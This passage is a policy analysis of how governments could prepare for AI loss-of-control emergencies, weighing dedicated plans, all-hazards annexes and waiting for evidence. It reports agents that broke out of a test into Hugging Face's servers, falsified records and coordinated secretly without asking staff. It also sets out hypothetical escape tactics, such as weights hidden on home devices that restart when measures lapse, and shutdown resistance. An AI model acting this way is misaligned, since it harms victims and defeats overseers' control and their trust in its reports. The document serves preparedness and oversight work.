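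The July intrusion also shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds apart. OpenAI's agents got around controls and falsified some records, which looks adversarial, but they were trying to pass a test rather than escape human control. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that responders need a way to tell the difference and that he does not provide one. Treating an unclear case as adversarial would probably be safer, because restarting too soon could release a hostile system.

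Gruetzemacher would use each class of measures only when the incident did roughly as much damage as the measures themselves would. This is a sensible starting point, but officials would also have to allow for false alarms. If shutting down a region's data centers would cost $20 billion and there is a one-in-four chance that the alarm is real, the shutdown would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than $80 billion in damage in a real escape. If the shutdown had only a 50% chance of working, the damage at stake would have to exceed $160 billion.

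These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on knowing whether the alarm is real. Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification.

Containment would not end the emergency, because the system could start running again when its computers were turned back on. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that prepares for this by hiding pieces of its weights on many people's home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when governments relax their measures. This would require access to a great many devices, and the restarted system would run slowly, but responders could not assume the system was gone just because they detected no activity on the network.

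Vermeer, a RAND researcher, has proposed sending a "hunter/killer" AI to remove such a system, as well as simpler programs that would compete with it for computing resources. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the system it was hunting, so it could become a second emergency. The surest method is to leave the networks disconnected or replace the equipment, but he thinks governments would be unlikely to do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

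### An outline plan

Taken together, the proposals suggest a plan with seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices an AI system acting outside its limits | Developers, computing companies, victims, whistleblowers |
| Verify | Experts establish what the system is, where it is running and whether anyone controls it | The developer, a government testing body, outside researchers |
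| Decide | Officials declare an emergency and authorize measures | A lead agency or minister; the head of government for the most drastic steps |
| Contain | Companies cut the system off from computers and networks, and in the worst case from power | The developer first, then data center, network and power companies |
| Inform the public | Officials explain what has happened and which services will stop | The lead minister, with the testing body |
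| Coordinate abroad | Governments share evidence and deal with copies on their own territory | Foreign ministries, AI institutes, technical teams |
| Recover | Responders remove what is left of the system and restore services | Developers and security agencies, then infrastructure and relief agencies |

Developers will usually see the first signs of a loss of control, but the proposals differ on how far to trust them to report what they see. Somani and colleagues ask governments to consider mandatory reporting, while Wasil and colleagues would also place inspectors at developers' sites. The plan would also need a way for victims to raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did in July.

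Verification is less developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* provides a warning scale. At Level 0, nobody has observed signs of loss of control. At Level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way. After the summer's escapes, the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rated the incidents at Level 2. Officials could use a rating like this to decide when to step up their preparations, but they would need other evidence to find out whether a particular system had escaped.

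Gruetzemacher thinks the response should still work if detection and verification go badly. This is plausible for smaller measures, since a company can isolate a data center first and investigate later. But he also wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, and he concedes that officials might not reach that confidence quickly.

The proposals differ most clearly on whether emergency measures should take effect automatically. Chatham House wants emergency powers to take effect automatically when an incident meets conditions set in advance. Officials could then demand data, restrict operations temporarily and open international channels, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. Gruetzemacher would limit automatic action mainly to accidental cases and wants people to authorize each measure taken against an adversary.

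A plan could combine the two approaches. Certain conditions would automatically bring the decision-makers together and let them demand information, but a named person would still have to approve a shutdown.

The proposals also differ on who should lead. Wasil and colleagues want a new preparedness unit, while CNAS would have the existing federal center for AI standards lead on AI risks. CNAS would also set up a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council. The center could start sooner than a new unit, but its work is testing models and writing standards, so it would have to learn how to manage an emergency.

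CNAS also recommends contingency planning for AI risk scenarios, mainly so that officials can change policy quickly when a danger appears. It says this would protect innovation, because a disaster could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

Exercises could show whether the people named in a plan can make these decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. Britain's AI Security Institute helped develop the sessions, so at least one government body already has experience with this kind of exercise.

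Containment would begin with the developer. Gruetzemacher argues that, without major new regulation, probably only developers could stop an adversarial incident while Class 0 measures were still enough. Chatham House wants them to build kill switches into their systems. If the system had spread further, the government would need the power to give orders to data centers and network companies. Here it would help to have a list of what else each shutdown would stop, as the Australian proposal suggests.

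The proposals give less attention to the public. Chatham House recommends making independently verified evidence available and devoting resources to public trust, because false stories spread quickly in a crisis. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that officials decide beforehand what evidence they will publish and justify any secrecy by citing a specific risk. A plan should probably also include a way to reach people without the internet, because responders might have shut part of it down and a persuasive AI system could imitate official messages.

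Chatham House proposes that governments draft international agreements before a crisis so that they are ready to use. Its model is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A US-led draft on phasing down a group of refrigerant gases was ready years before countries agreed to the change in 2016. A draft for AI would settle the main obligations and wording in advance, with sections that governments could adapt to the crisis. They could put off the hardest arguments, such as those over enforcement and sovereignty, until they needed to bring the agreement into force. In a loss of control, though, those arguments might delay the response.

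Chatham House also proposes rapid-response teams of technical experts, formed first among allies because they already share intelligence. CNAS proposes discussing incident response with adversaries as well. Allied teams would be easier to set up, but they could do little about copies of an AI running in a rival country's data centers. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no single country could manage a widely distributed incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

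Governments might also blame one another by mistake. In RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran four times, players acted as the president's top security advisers during an attack. They learned only in the second of two turns that AI agents outside anyone's control were behind it. The forum post recommends contacting a foreign government through an existing technical channel before accusing it in public.

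During recovery, there would be pressure to turn everything back on. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping the other limits until responders have removed the threat. If this took weeks, the measures could disrupt supplies of food and medicine, so relief agencies would have to prepare for the side effects of the response as well as the original damage. CNAS also proposes a formal review after each incident so that officials could improve the plan.

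### Could such a plan work?

Some steps would require new laws, and experts have been pessimistic about getting them. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They considered most of the categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the end they had become more skeptical about the feasibility of most of them.

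The experts thought the two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory standards, and government restrictions on who may do what. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

Romanosky and colleagues asked experts how to encourage developers to make a catastrophe less likely, so the experts' ratings do not measure how well an emergency plan would work. The ratings are somewhat relevant to the detection step, because the experts favored rewarding disclosure. They give less support to steps that depend on the government ordering companies to act. But the experts answered more than a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, and Illinois has since made annual audits mandatory for large developers.

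A more fundamental objection is that an incident involving a sufficiently capable AI system would be unmanageable, even with a plan. Gruetzemacher attributes this assumption to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. If a system were far more intelligent than people, it could anticipate the plan and wait to act until nobody could stop it. Ordinary cyber responders might be able to handle a weaker system without a dedicated plan.

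The drastic options that Vermeer examined give this objection some support. They are the hunter AI, a shutdown of the global internet, and high-altitude nuclear explosions to disable electronics. None is certain to work, and each could do enormous harm. Vermeer considers a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult.

Gruetzemacher replies that people do not have to outsmart such a system if they can confine it with physical and mathematical limits it cannot get around. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from a facility that people control, and power stations could have physical shutoffs that no software can override. These barriers would force the system to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help it, and would make it more likely to fail or be discovered. In his terms, such measures could turn some impossible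 cases into extremely costly ones.

He adds that a system might not be able to wait for the perfect moment. If it expected its developer to replace it soon, it might risk acting early, when responders still had a chance. Stockpiles of food and backup power could also help, because leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the public could get through it. A credible threat of shutdown might in turn deter a system from trying to take over.

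This reply is persuasive for systems between the two extremes. OpenAI could still shut its agents down in July. A somewhat more capable system might copy itself onto outside computers but be unable to defeat every government, and a plan could make a real difference in that case.

The reply is weaker for a superintelligent system, because it assumes that today's most secure designs would withstand one. Even if they did, somebody would have to install the barriers first. Gruetzemacher admits it is unclear which organization could manage such a large program, and that many of the measures might have little effect unless countries adopted them worldwide.

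## The case for relying on all-hazards planning

All-hazards planning means preparing for the consequences that many emergencies share, whatever their cause. Its supporters can argue that governments don't need a separate plan for AI loss of control. Most of the public would experience such an event as a blackout, a dead phone or a crowded hospital, and emergency services already prepare for those. A plan for one kind of AI disaster might never match the real event, while backup power and emergency radios would be useful in almost any disaster. Few writers use this argument directly against an AI plan, but it draws on principles that American and British planners have used for years.

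### How all-hazards planning works

FEMA advises American states and cities to put the tasks that many hazards share into one base plan, so that they don't need a separate plan for each hazard. Its main example is evacuation. Floods, wildfires and chemical spills develop at different speeds and affect areas of different sizes, but in all three officials may have to order people out and open shelters, and they do this in much the same way. ICMA (2026), an association of local government managers, still recommended FEMA's approach to towns and cities in July.

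The principle also applies to deliberate harm. FEMA calls terrorism "a motivation rather than a mode of attack", because fire and ambulance crews do much the same work after an attack as after a comparable accident. After an attack, the authorities must also investigate who was responsible and protect people from a second one. By the same reasoning, a shelter manager's work would be much the same whether an AI system or a storm had cut off the power.

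FEMA expects planners to combine three approaches to building general abilities. In scenario-based planning, they describe a particular event and work out its effects. In function-based planning, they list the jobs that any emergency requires and decide which agency will do each one. In capabilities-based planning, they check whether a government has the people, training, equipment and facilities to do those jobs in a wide range of scenarios. A city might work out how many people it could shelter for a week without mains electricity, then compare that with how many would need shelter after a hurricane, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

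The UK government takes a similar approach. It accepts that nobody can predict exactly how a risk will unfold, and prepares for common consequences, such as disruption to essential services, "regardless of their cause". It keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams that it can use in any emergency.

### Why a detailed scenario can mislead

Britain's experience with Covid-19 shows the risk of preparing for only one version of a disaster. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that officials had based their worst-case scenario for a pandemic on influenza. Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, and Britain's stockpile of flu drugs was of little use against it. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

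The inquiry also criticized the flu strategy for concentrating on coping with the effects of a disease instead of stopping its spread. That weakens the case for all-hazards planning, which is best at coping with effects. The government also kept planning specifically for pandemics. According to the Cabinet Office, the government widened its approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread and held the country's largest ever pandemic exercise. The equivalent for AI would be a plan that covered several kinds of loss of control.

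Wasil and colleagues' 2024 paper described a scenario in which a model tried to take over, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face two years later were trying to cheat on a test. Officials who had prepared for the 2024 scenario specifically could have been watching for the wrong signs. Some of the paper's remedies, such as a government hotline for worried employees, might have helped in either case because they did not depend on the details of the scenario.

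Lee Clarke, an American sociologist, gave another reason to distrust specialized plans in the 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. Clarke studied plans for disasters that organizations had rarely or never handled, including huge oil spills and nuclear war, and called many of them "fantasy documents". Such plans reassured the public and regulators that someone was in control, but their writers had no good way of knowing whether they would work. One covered a major oil spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, responders could not deliver the cleanup promised in the plan.

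A loss-of-control plan could easily become a fantasy document, meaning one that reassures people but wouldn't work in practice. Nobody has ever had to contain an AI that escaped human control, so planners have no direct experience of it, and ministers might want to publish something quickly after an alarming incident. The plan could do harm if it reassured officials so much that they put off buying the equipment or passing the laws they would need.

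But Clarke's argument also applies to all-hazards planning. Clarke noticed that planners often make a strange danger seem manageable by comparing it to a familiar one. For example, American civil defense officials likened emptying cities before a nuclear war to evacuating them before a hurricane. A planner who treats loss of control as another large power cut may be making the same mistake.

### What happened in the "Robot Insurgency" exercise

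RAND's exercise gives some idea of what people would want if they had to manage a loss of control without a plan written for it. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who needed no preparation. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations.

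In the first turn, the players, acting as the president's security advisers, learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate with anyone.

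Attribution, or working out who was responsible, caused the most difficulty because the players wanted a different response for each possible attacker and did not think the United States could do both. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to ready forces in case it also moved against Taiwan. If an AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the system spread further.

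The players also didn't know which machines to shut down or which infrastructure to disconnect first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which did not identify what was most at risk. Two of the four groups discussed how to guide the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

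In the first turn, players could not settle who was responsible, so they looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whatever the answer. They suggested strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second turn, every group also wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care.

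This is good evidence that decision-makers would value general preparations. A water company with strong defenses and a working backup is better protected against a hostile government, a criminal gang or an AI system. But Smith and colleagues recorded what players asked for and did not test whether stronger defenses would have stopped the agents. Some of the no-regret steps are also rather specialized. To isolate a data center quickly, for example, a government needs to know who runs it, what else depends on it and who can give the order. Besides a response plan, the same players asked for a way to counterattack the AI and a channel to China for discussing a rogue system.

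### Jackson's case for resilience

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper from July, makes the fullest argument for general preparation. Jackson starts from Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex technology, when the parts of a system interact in ways nobody foresaw and are so closely connected that one failure quickly causes another. Companies are now adding AI agents to supply chains, power systems and other networks that already fit this description. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents" even if developers work hard to prevent them.

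On this view, a country should judge its AI policy by the benefits that remain after subtracting the costs of accidents. In one of Jackson's illustrations, a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival but has accident costs 5 percent lower eventually overtakes it. The figures are notional, but the example gives governments a reason to fund resilience even if they care mostly about competing with other countries.

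Unlike many other responses, most resilience measures work before anyone knows who or what caused the damage. A hospital can switch to its generator while investigators still disagree about the cause. The players in the RAND exercise would have benefited from more options like that.

Jackson's examples range from households to governments. People who let an AI agent manage their money would keep some in an account the agent can't reach. Power and water companies would keep a way of operating without AI, and emergency services would have a fallback if an AI system disrupted their communications. Data center operators would learn to isolate one customer's system without shutting down the whole building. Some of these measures would be expensive, since companies would have to maintain manual methods alongside automated ones. Companies may also spend too little on protection if they expect the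 damage to reach them through a less careful supplier or customer.

All-hazards spending is attractive partly because it would also help in other emergencies. Suppose that a loss of control has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and that a dedicated AI plan would prevent 40 percent of the damage. For the same money, the government could buy backup communications that would prevent only 10 percent of that damage, but also 10 percent of the damage from other major emergencies, which have a combined chance of 20 percent a year. If every emergency did equal damage, the communications would prevent about five times as much damage on average as the dedicated plan. The plan would be the better purchase only if a loss of control did more than about seven times as much damage as another emergency.

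The numbers are invented, but the answer depends on how bad a loss of control would be. Jackson cites an estimate that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost about $13 billion worldwide. The least expensive loss-of-control scenario that Stix and colleagues priced would cost a little over twice as much, so general preparation might be the better choice for a case like that. For the scenarios that end in human extinction, a dedicated plan could be worth more than the radios even if it helped only a little.

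Jackson sets such extremes aside and concentrates on incidents short of a national catastrophe. The paper therefore strongly supports resilience against precursor incidents and the milder forms of bounded loss of control, but hardly covers the worst cases. Jackson also does not treat general preparation as sufficient, and wants state and local governments to find out where companies are using AI, include AI incidents in plans and exercises, and check whether they have the legal authority to respond.

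For example, if an AI system caused a power cut, the effects might look like those of a large thunderstorm. But responders might have to find and shut down the AI system destabilizing the grid, then remove bad data from the power company's computers, instead of clearing trees from the lines.

### One scenario, ten capabilities

A worked example can show which parts of the response existing arrangements would cover. Suppose a developer's research model copies itself onto rented servers in three commercial data centers, two in the United States and one abroad. It gets into the control systems of a regional power company and a mobile phone network, and two million people lose electricity and phone service. At first, nobody knows that an AI system is responsible. The table roughly assesses ten capabilities that officials would need.

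| Capability | Would it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mass care | Yes | People need shelter, food and water whatever caused the blackout |
| Emergency medical care | Yes | Hospitals already prepare to run on generators |
| Public warning | Mostly | Sirens and broadcast radio can work without the phone network |
| Help from other regions | Partly | Neighbors can send crews and supplies unless they have the same problem |
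| Restoring power | Partly | Engineers can restart the grid, but the model could shut it down again |
| Assessing the situation | Partly | Officials can map the blackout, but not where the model is running |
| Trusted communications | No | The model might read or imitate responders' messages |
| Attribution | No | The attack would look like the work of hackers or a hostile government |
| Authority over data centers | No | It is unclear who could order an operator to disconnect a customer |
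| Removing the cause | No | Someone has to find and stop every copy |

The first three capabilities would save the most lives in the early days, and a city that had prepared well for hurricanes would have most of what it needed. Help from other regions is less certain. In Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), George Franco, a retired US Army officer, points out that Americans usually rely on unaffected regions to send responders after a disaster. An attack using AI, or an AI system acting on its own, could cause crises in many regions at once. Franco also suspects that the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which hackers attacked in 2021, had not prepared properly to shut it down and restart it by hand. Engineers can restore power manually only if they have kept the equipment and practiced using it.

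Better general planning could fix some of the failures. Franco recommends the US military's practice of having four ways to communicate, so that soldiers can switch to the next when one fails. A radio network separate from the internet would help against a hostile government as well as an AI system. Only one of the four groups in the RAND exercise raised the problem of trusted communications, which suggests officials could overlook it.

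Attribution is harder because it needs experts who can quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model, and the players in the exercise noted that most of these experts work for private companies. Authority over data centers is also a specialized problem. Emergency crews can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson expects a much more complicated decision if officials only suspect that a data center is running a harmful agent. Many customers may share the building, and the operator may not be able to tell whose system is causing the trouble. Without preparation, officials could take too long to find out what to turn off.

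In the table, general capabilities work well for looking after people and badly for dealing with the AI system itself. This division is normal in emergency planning. FEMA's outline for a plan on long power cuts, for example, covers how a community would cope but not how to restore the electricity. Planners can usually set the cause aside because a storm passes by itself and a power company knows how to repair its own lines.

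Neither would be true in this example. The model could keep running for as long as it had computers, and it could undo repairs. No agency has the job of stopping it. General preparations might keep people safe for weeks, which would be extremely valuable if containment were slow, but they would not end the emergency.

### Adding an annex to the general plan

All-hazards planning already allows planners to add an annex to the general plan for a hazard that needs special treatment. FEMA says such an annex typically explains how responders will assess and control the hazard, protect infrastructure, warn the public, choose protective measures, stabilize the situation and recover. An AI annex could refer to the general plan for shelters and medical care and focus on assessing and controlling the AI system, where the worked example shows the largest gaps.

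The closest model is probably FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023). Ordinary responders cannot detect radiation without specialists, and the same is true of a hidden AI system. The annex sets out which federal agencies have primary authority and describes expert groups that measure radiation and predict where it will travel. It has separate appendices for deliberate incidents, incidents abroad and accidents at commercial nuclear plants. It covers coordination between agencies and leaves detailed operations to the departments' own plans.

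An AI annex could follow much the same structure. It would name a lead agency and assign a technical body to identify the model and trace its copies, much as radiation specialists trace a plume. It would list contacts at developers and data centers and the legal basis for any order to disconnect. Separate appendices could cover cases in which a person was found to be directing the system and those that began abroad.

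An annex on AI loss of control could cover several scenarios, so planners would not have to predict which one will occur. FEMA suggests that a hurricane annex include options for each major path the storm might take. An AI annex could have one set of steps for a model that is still on its developer's computers and another for a model with copies elsewhere. FEMA also asks planners to write down what would trigger exceptional measures. For AI, the triggers might include evidence that a model's weights had left the company.

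American emergency managers could start from one of FEMA's *Planning Guides*, which was developed with CISA and helps state and local officials write a plan or annex for cyber incidents. A supplement on AI systems would be quicker to produce than a new plan. But if officials only added a few paragraphs on AI to a cyber annex, they could end up defaulting to cyber arrangements, as Grundy and Sadler say Australia does.

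The annex also greatly narrows the disagreement with supporters of a dedicated plan, such as Grundy and Sadler, who want Australia's AI plan to fit within its existing crisis framework. The document's label, plan or annex, matters less than whether it gives someone the ability to stop the system.

In a nuclear accident, federal officials can rely on a regulator that licenses power plants and knows how each one works. No US agency has comparable powers over AI developers, and adding an AI annex to an emergency plan cannot create them. An annex that named a lead agency with no power to give orders to data centers would be close to one of Clarke's fantasy documents. An exercise could expose the problem fairly cheaply. The agency would ask a data center operator to find and disconnect a test system, and time how long it took.

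## The case for waiting until there is more evidence

Skeptics doubt that officials know enough about loss of control to prepare for it, whether through a dedicated plan or an AI annex. They argue that a plan would be based on a guess, because experts disagree about how likely the danger is. It would also take planners away from better-understood risks and lend official credibility to a threat that may not exist. Hardly anyone has made this case against emergency plans specifically. Most skeptics write about regulating AI or how much attention it deserves, but their arguments apply fairly well to emergency plans too.

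### Why a plan might be premature

Much of the argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course to hit. Research can't settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way, because that depends on decisions leaders have not yet made.

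Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to test AI systems on minor jobs before trusting them with important ones. They think that if a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and say better AI can also help detect it. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face complicates this argument, because OpenAI's agents gained access to another company's servers during a test, though nobody had trusted them with that access.

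Their objection to probability estimates is stronger. Insurers can count past car accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds exactly, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases to count nor a precise model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that forecasts may be reasonable for one year or even five, but are almost useless for policy beyond that. The objection counts heavily against planning around the chance of human extinction this century, but less against Britain's risk register, which looks only two or five years ahead.

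Even over five years, planners would have trouble knowing what to prepare for. Bengio and colleagues found too few detailed accounts of how a loss of control might unfold, and no reliable way to tell when a model has become dangerous enough to require action. A plan based on a guess could assign responsibilities to the wrong people. For example, a plan written in early 2026 might well have relied on the developer to raise the alarm, but in July the victim raised it first.

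Planners' time is also limited. Britain's register already has 87 standalone risks, and each new one needs a scenario, a lead department and exercises. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published in 2025 by the Washington think tank Brookings, advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks while making sure they understand the existential one. Brookings does not have a single position on this. Its *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* lists loss of control, with cybersecurity and biological risks, among the few dangers that people can clearly describe and measure. After the summer's incidents, Brookings put the question to its scholars again in a September 2026 collection, *Is the AI existential threat real*.

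The remaining worry is that an emergency plan could lend authority to later restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In their experience, many opponents of California's earlier AI safety bill felt that the government was overstepping, because the reasons given for it convinced only people who already shared its assumptions. An emergency plan restricts nobody when it is published, but once an official document lists loss of control as a national risk, a minister who wants power over data centers can cite it instead of making the case again.

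Official fears have produced bad rules before. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan want a higher standard of proof for measures against harms nobody has yet seen, especially when the burden falls on people who did not cause them.

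The UK government also prefers to act on evidence, but mainly when it makes law. A 2023 white paper promised to respond to AI risks "in a proportionate manner", according to the House of Lords Library. Labour then promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but had published no bill by the start of 2026. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, spoke of acting in specific areas rather than through one large bill. Despite this caution about legislation, the government commissioned the RAND study by Somani and colleagues on preparing for loss-of-control emergencies.

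### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not call for a loss-of-control plan. However, it warns that managing this risk could require "substantial advance preparation" despite the uncertainty.

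Waiting makes sense if the evidence will arrive before the harm and leave enough time to prepare. The astronomers tracking the asteroid YR4 had about seven years before a possible impact, and they knew that more observations would improve their estimate. Officials waiting for evidence about AI have no such assurance. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so a good result could become less reassuring as models improve.

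There may also be no single discovery that settles the question. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of its researchers describes loss of control as gradual. A model might withhold information, later mislead people and eventually act against their wishes, while seeming normal most of the time. People often dismiss the early signs as glitches. A government that intends to wait should write down which signs would make it stop waiting. Otherwise, it could treat each new incident as slightly too weak to act on.

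Evidence can also change quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents reliably failed at longer tasks. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents sustained a hacking campaign for about four and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Skeptics could fairly say that a plan written in February would already need revising, but a government that had decided then to wait for a few years of research would also have had to reconsider by the summer.

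### Two readings of the July intrusion

Many security specialists see the intrusion as a failure of ordinary precautions. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the cyber threat tracking company Recorded Future, takes this view and warns against inflated claims about such events. One finding in OpenAI's public account strongly supports this view. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them during the tests. OpenAI concluded that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

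Others object to calling the agents "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides the real issues. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also rejects the word but agrees that the systems pose risks. The criticism is reasonable, since OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. But using a different word would not make the agents easier to stop, and a hospital would still need help if an agent disabled its computers.

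People who see the intrusion as a warning give more weight to the agents' behavior than to the weak precautions. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) quotes a conversation about the agents' secret message boards. The journalist Ezra Klein points out that the agents never asked anyone at the company whether they should be coordinating there, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, adds that they never even mentioned it. In November Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the warning that Hindustan Times (2026) headlined *‘Significant loss of control’*. But July's events did not meet the definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use.

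In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They report that AI safety researchers largely see a crisis of alignment and expect it to worsen as agents learn to reason covertly. They note that further cases came to light in late summer, including an attempt by OpenAI's agents to upload malicious software to a public code repository. More cases do not settle whether the cause is misalignment or poor security, because AI companies may share bad security habits as well as similar models.

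Some future observations could help to decide it.

| What to observe | If July was mainly a security failure | If July was a warning of worse |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes after companies isolate their tests and turn on monitors | They become rare, even with stronger models | They continue, as stronger models find new ways out |
| Agents that have an easy way to ask permission | They usually ask | They often go ahead without asking |
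| Agents' written reasoning | It still reveals plans to break rules | It reveals less, while the rule-breaking continues |
| Agents' response when staff shut them down | They stop | They hide, copy themselves or resist |

The comparison in the top row could be made soonest, since companies can now follow the practices that US agencies published in October. But it would work only if companies reported their near misses. Otherwise, a drop in known escapes might only mean that companies were reporting less. Researchers could test requests for permission at any time. Resistance to shutdown would be the clearest evidence, but if it first appeared outside a laboratory, officials would learn about the danger during the emergency.

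The two readings also overlap, because a company can make an ordinary mistake and discover something alarming as a result. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the events of July to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that spread by accident to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Administrators who happened to know one another improvised a defense. Five weeks later, the first Computer Emergency Response Team was announced. It started with four part-time workers.

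This history partly supports waiting. According to the essay, speculating about what AI agents may do is likely to bring little benefit, and the founders of the 1988 team knew what kind of attack they were preparing for. But the wider network of response teams took about 15 more years to build, and the essay urges people to start building the equivalent for AI agents now. If the right time to prepare is after an accident that does fairly little damage, preparation should start now, because such an accident has already happened.

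Companies have already begun shaping the response, so officials who wait may find that businesses have defined the problem for them. Soon after the intrusion, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort on behalf of openly available models.

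### Is a draft plan cheap enough to write anyway?

Supporters of planning can reply that drafting a plan is far less burdensome than regulating. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes that governments prepare to regulate instead of choosing between regulating now and doing nothing. Governments would build capable institutions, give them flexible authority and ensure they can get the information they need. The paper argues that this preparation takes years, so it has to start before the most powerful systems exist. It assumes that such systems are possible and does not try to persuade readers who disagree.

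By a rough calculation, a plan could be worth its cost even if a loss of control is very unlikely. Ten officials working for a year might cost $2 million. If their plan reduced the damage from the least costly scenario that Stix and colleagues priced, about $30 billion, by 1 percent, it would save $300 million. The work would pay for itself if the chance of such an event while the plan was in use exceeded about 0.7 percent. Someone who was 90 percent sure that the risk was zero could still support the plan if they put the chance at 7 percent or more in the event that they were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust any such percentage. The saving is also uncertain, because the plan would save nothing if nobody could carry it out.

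But they support much of what a draft plan would need. The policies they think would help however AI develops include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also want policymakers to be readier to change course if AI develops differently than expected. They disagree with supporters of a plan mostly about controls on who may build or release powerful models, which a response plan need not include.

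The objection about authority applies even if a draft costs little, because a short document written by ten people can carry as much official weight as an expensive program. Keeping the draft secret would reduce its influence on the public, but it would also prevent outsiders from challenging its assumptions.

Officials can meet more of the objection by limiting what the plan claims. The plan could start with events that have already happened, such as agents breaking into another company's systems, and extend only to the next step, in which copies of a model run on outside computers. It could state what is unknown, avoid estimating the chance of extinction, and expire after a year unless officials renewed it. The government would then be endorsing only observed behavior and a modest extension of it. The plan would also identify who handles the next victim's report, which is useful whether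 the July incident was a security failure or a warning about loss of control.

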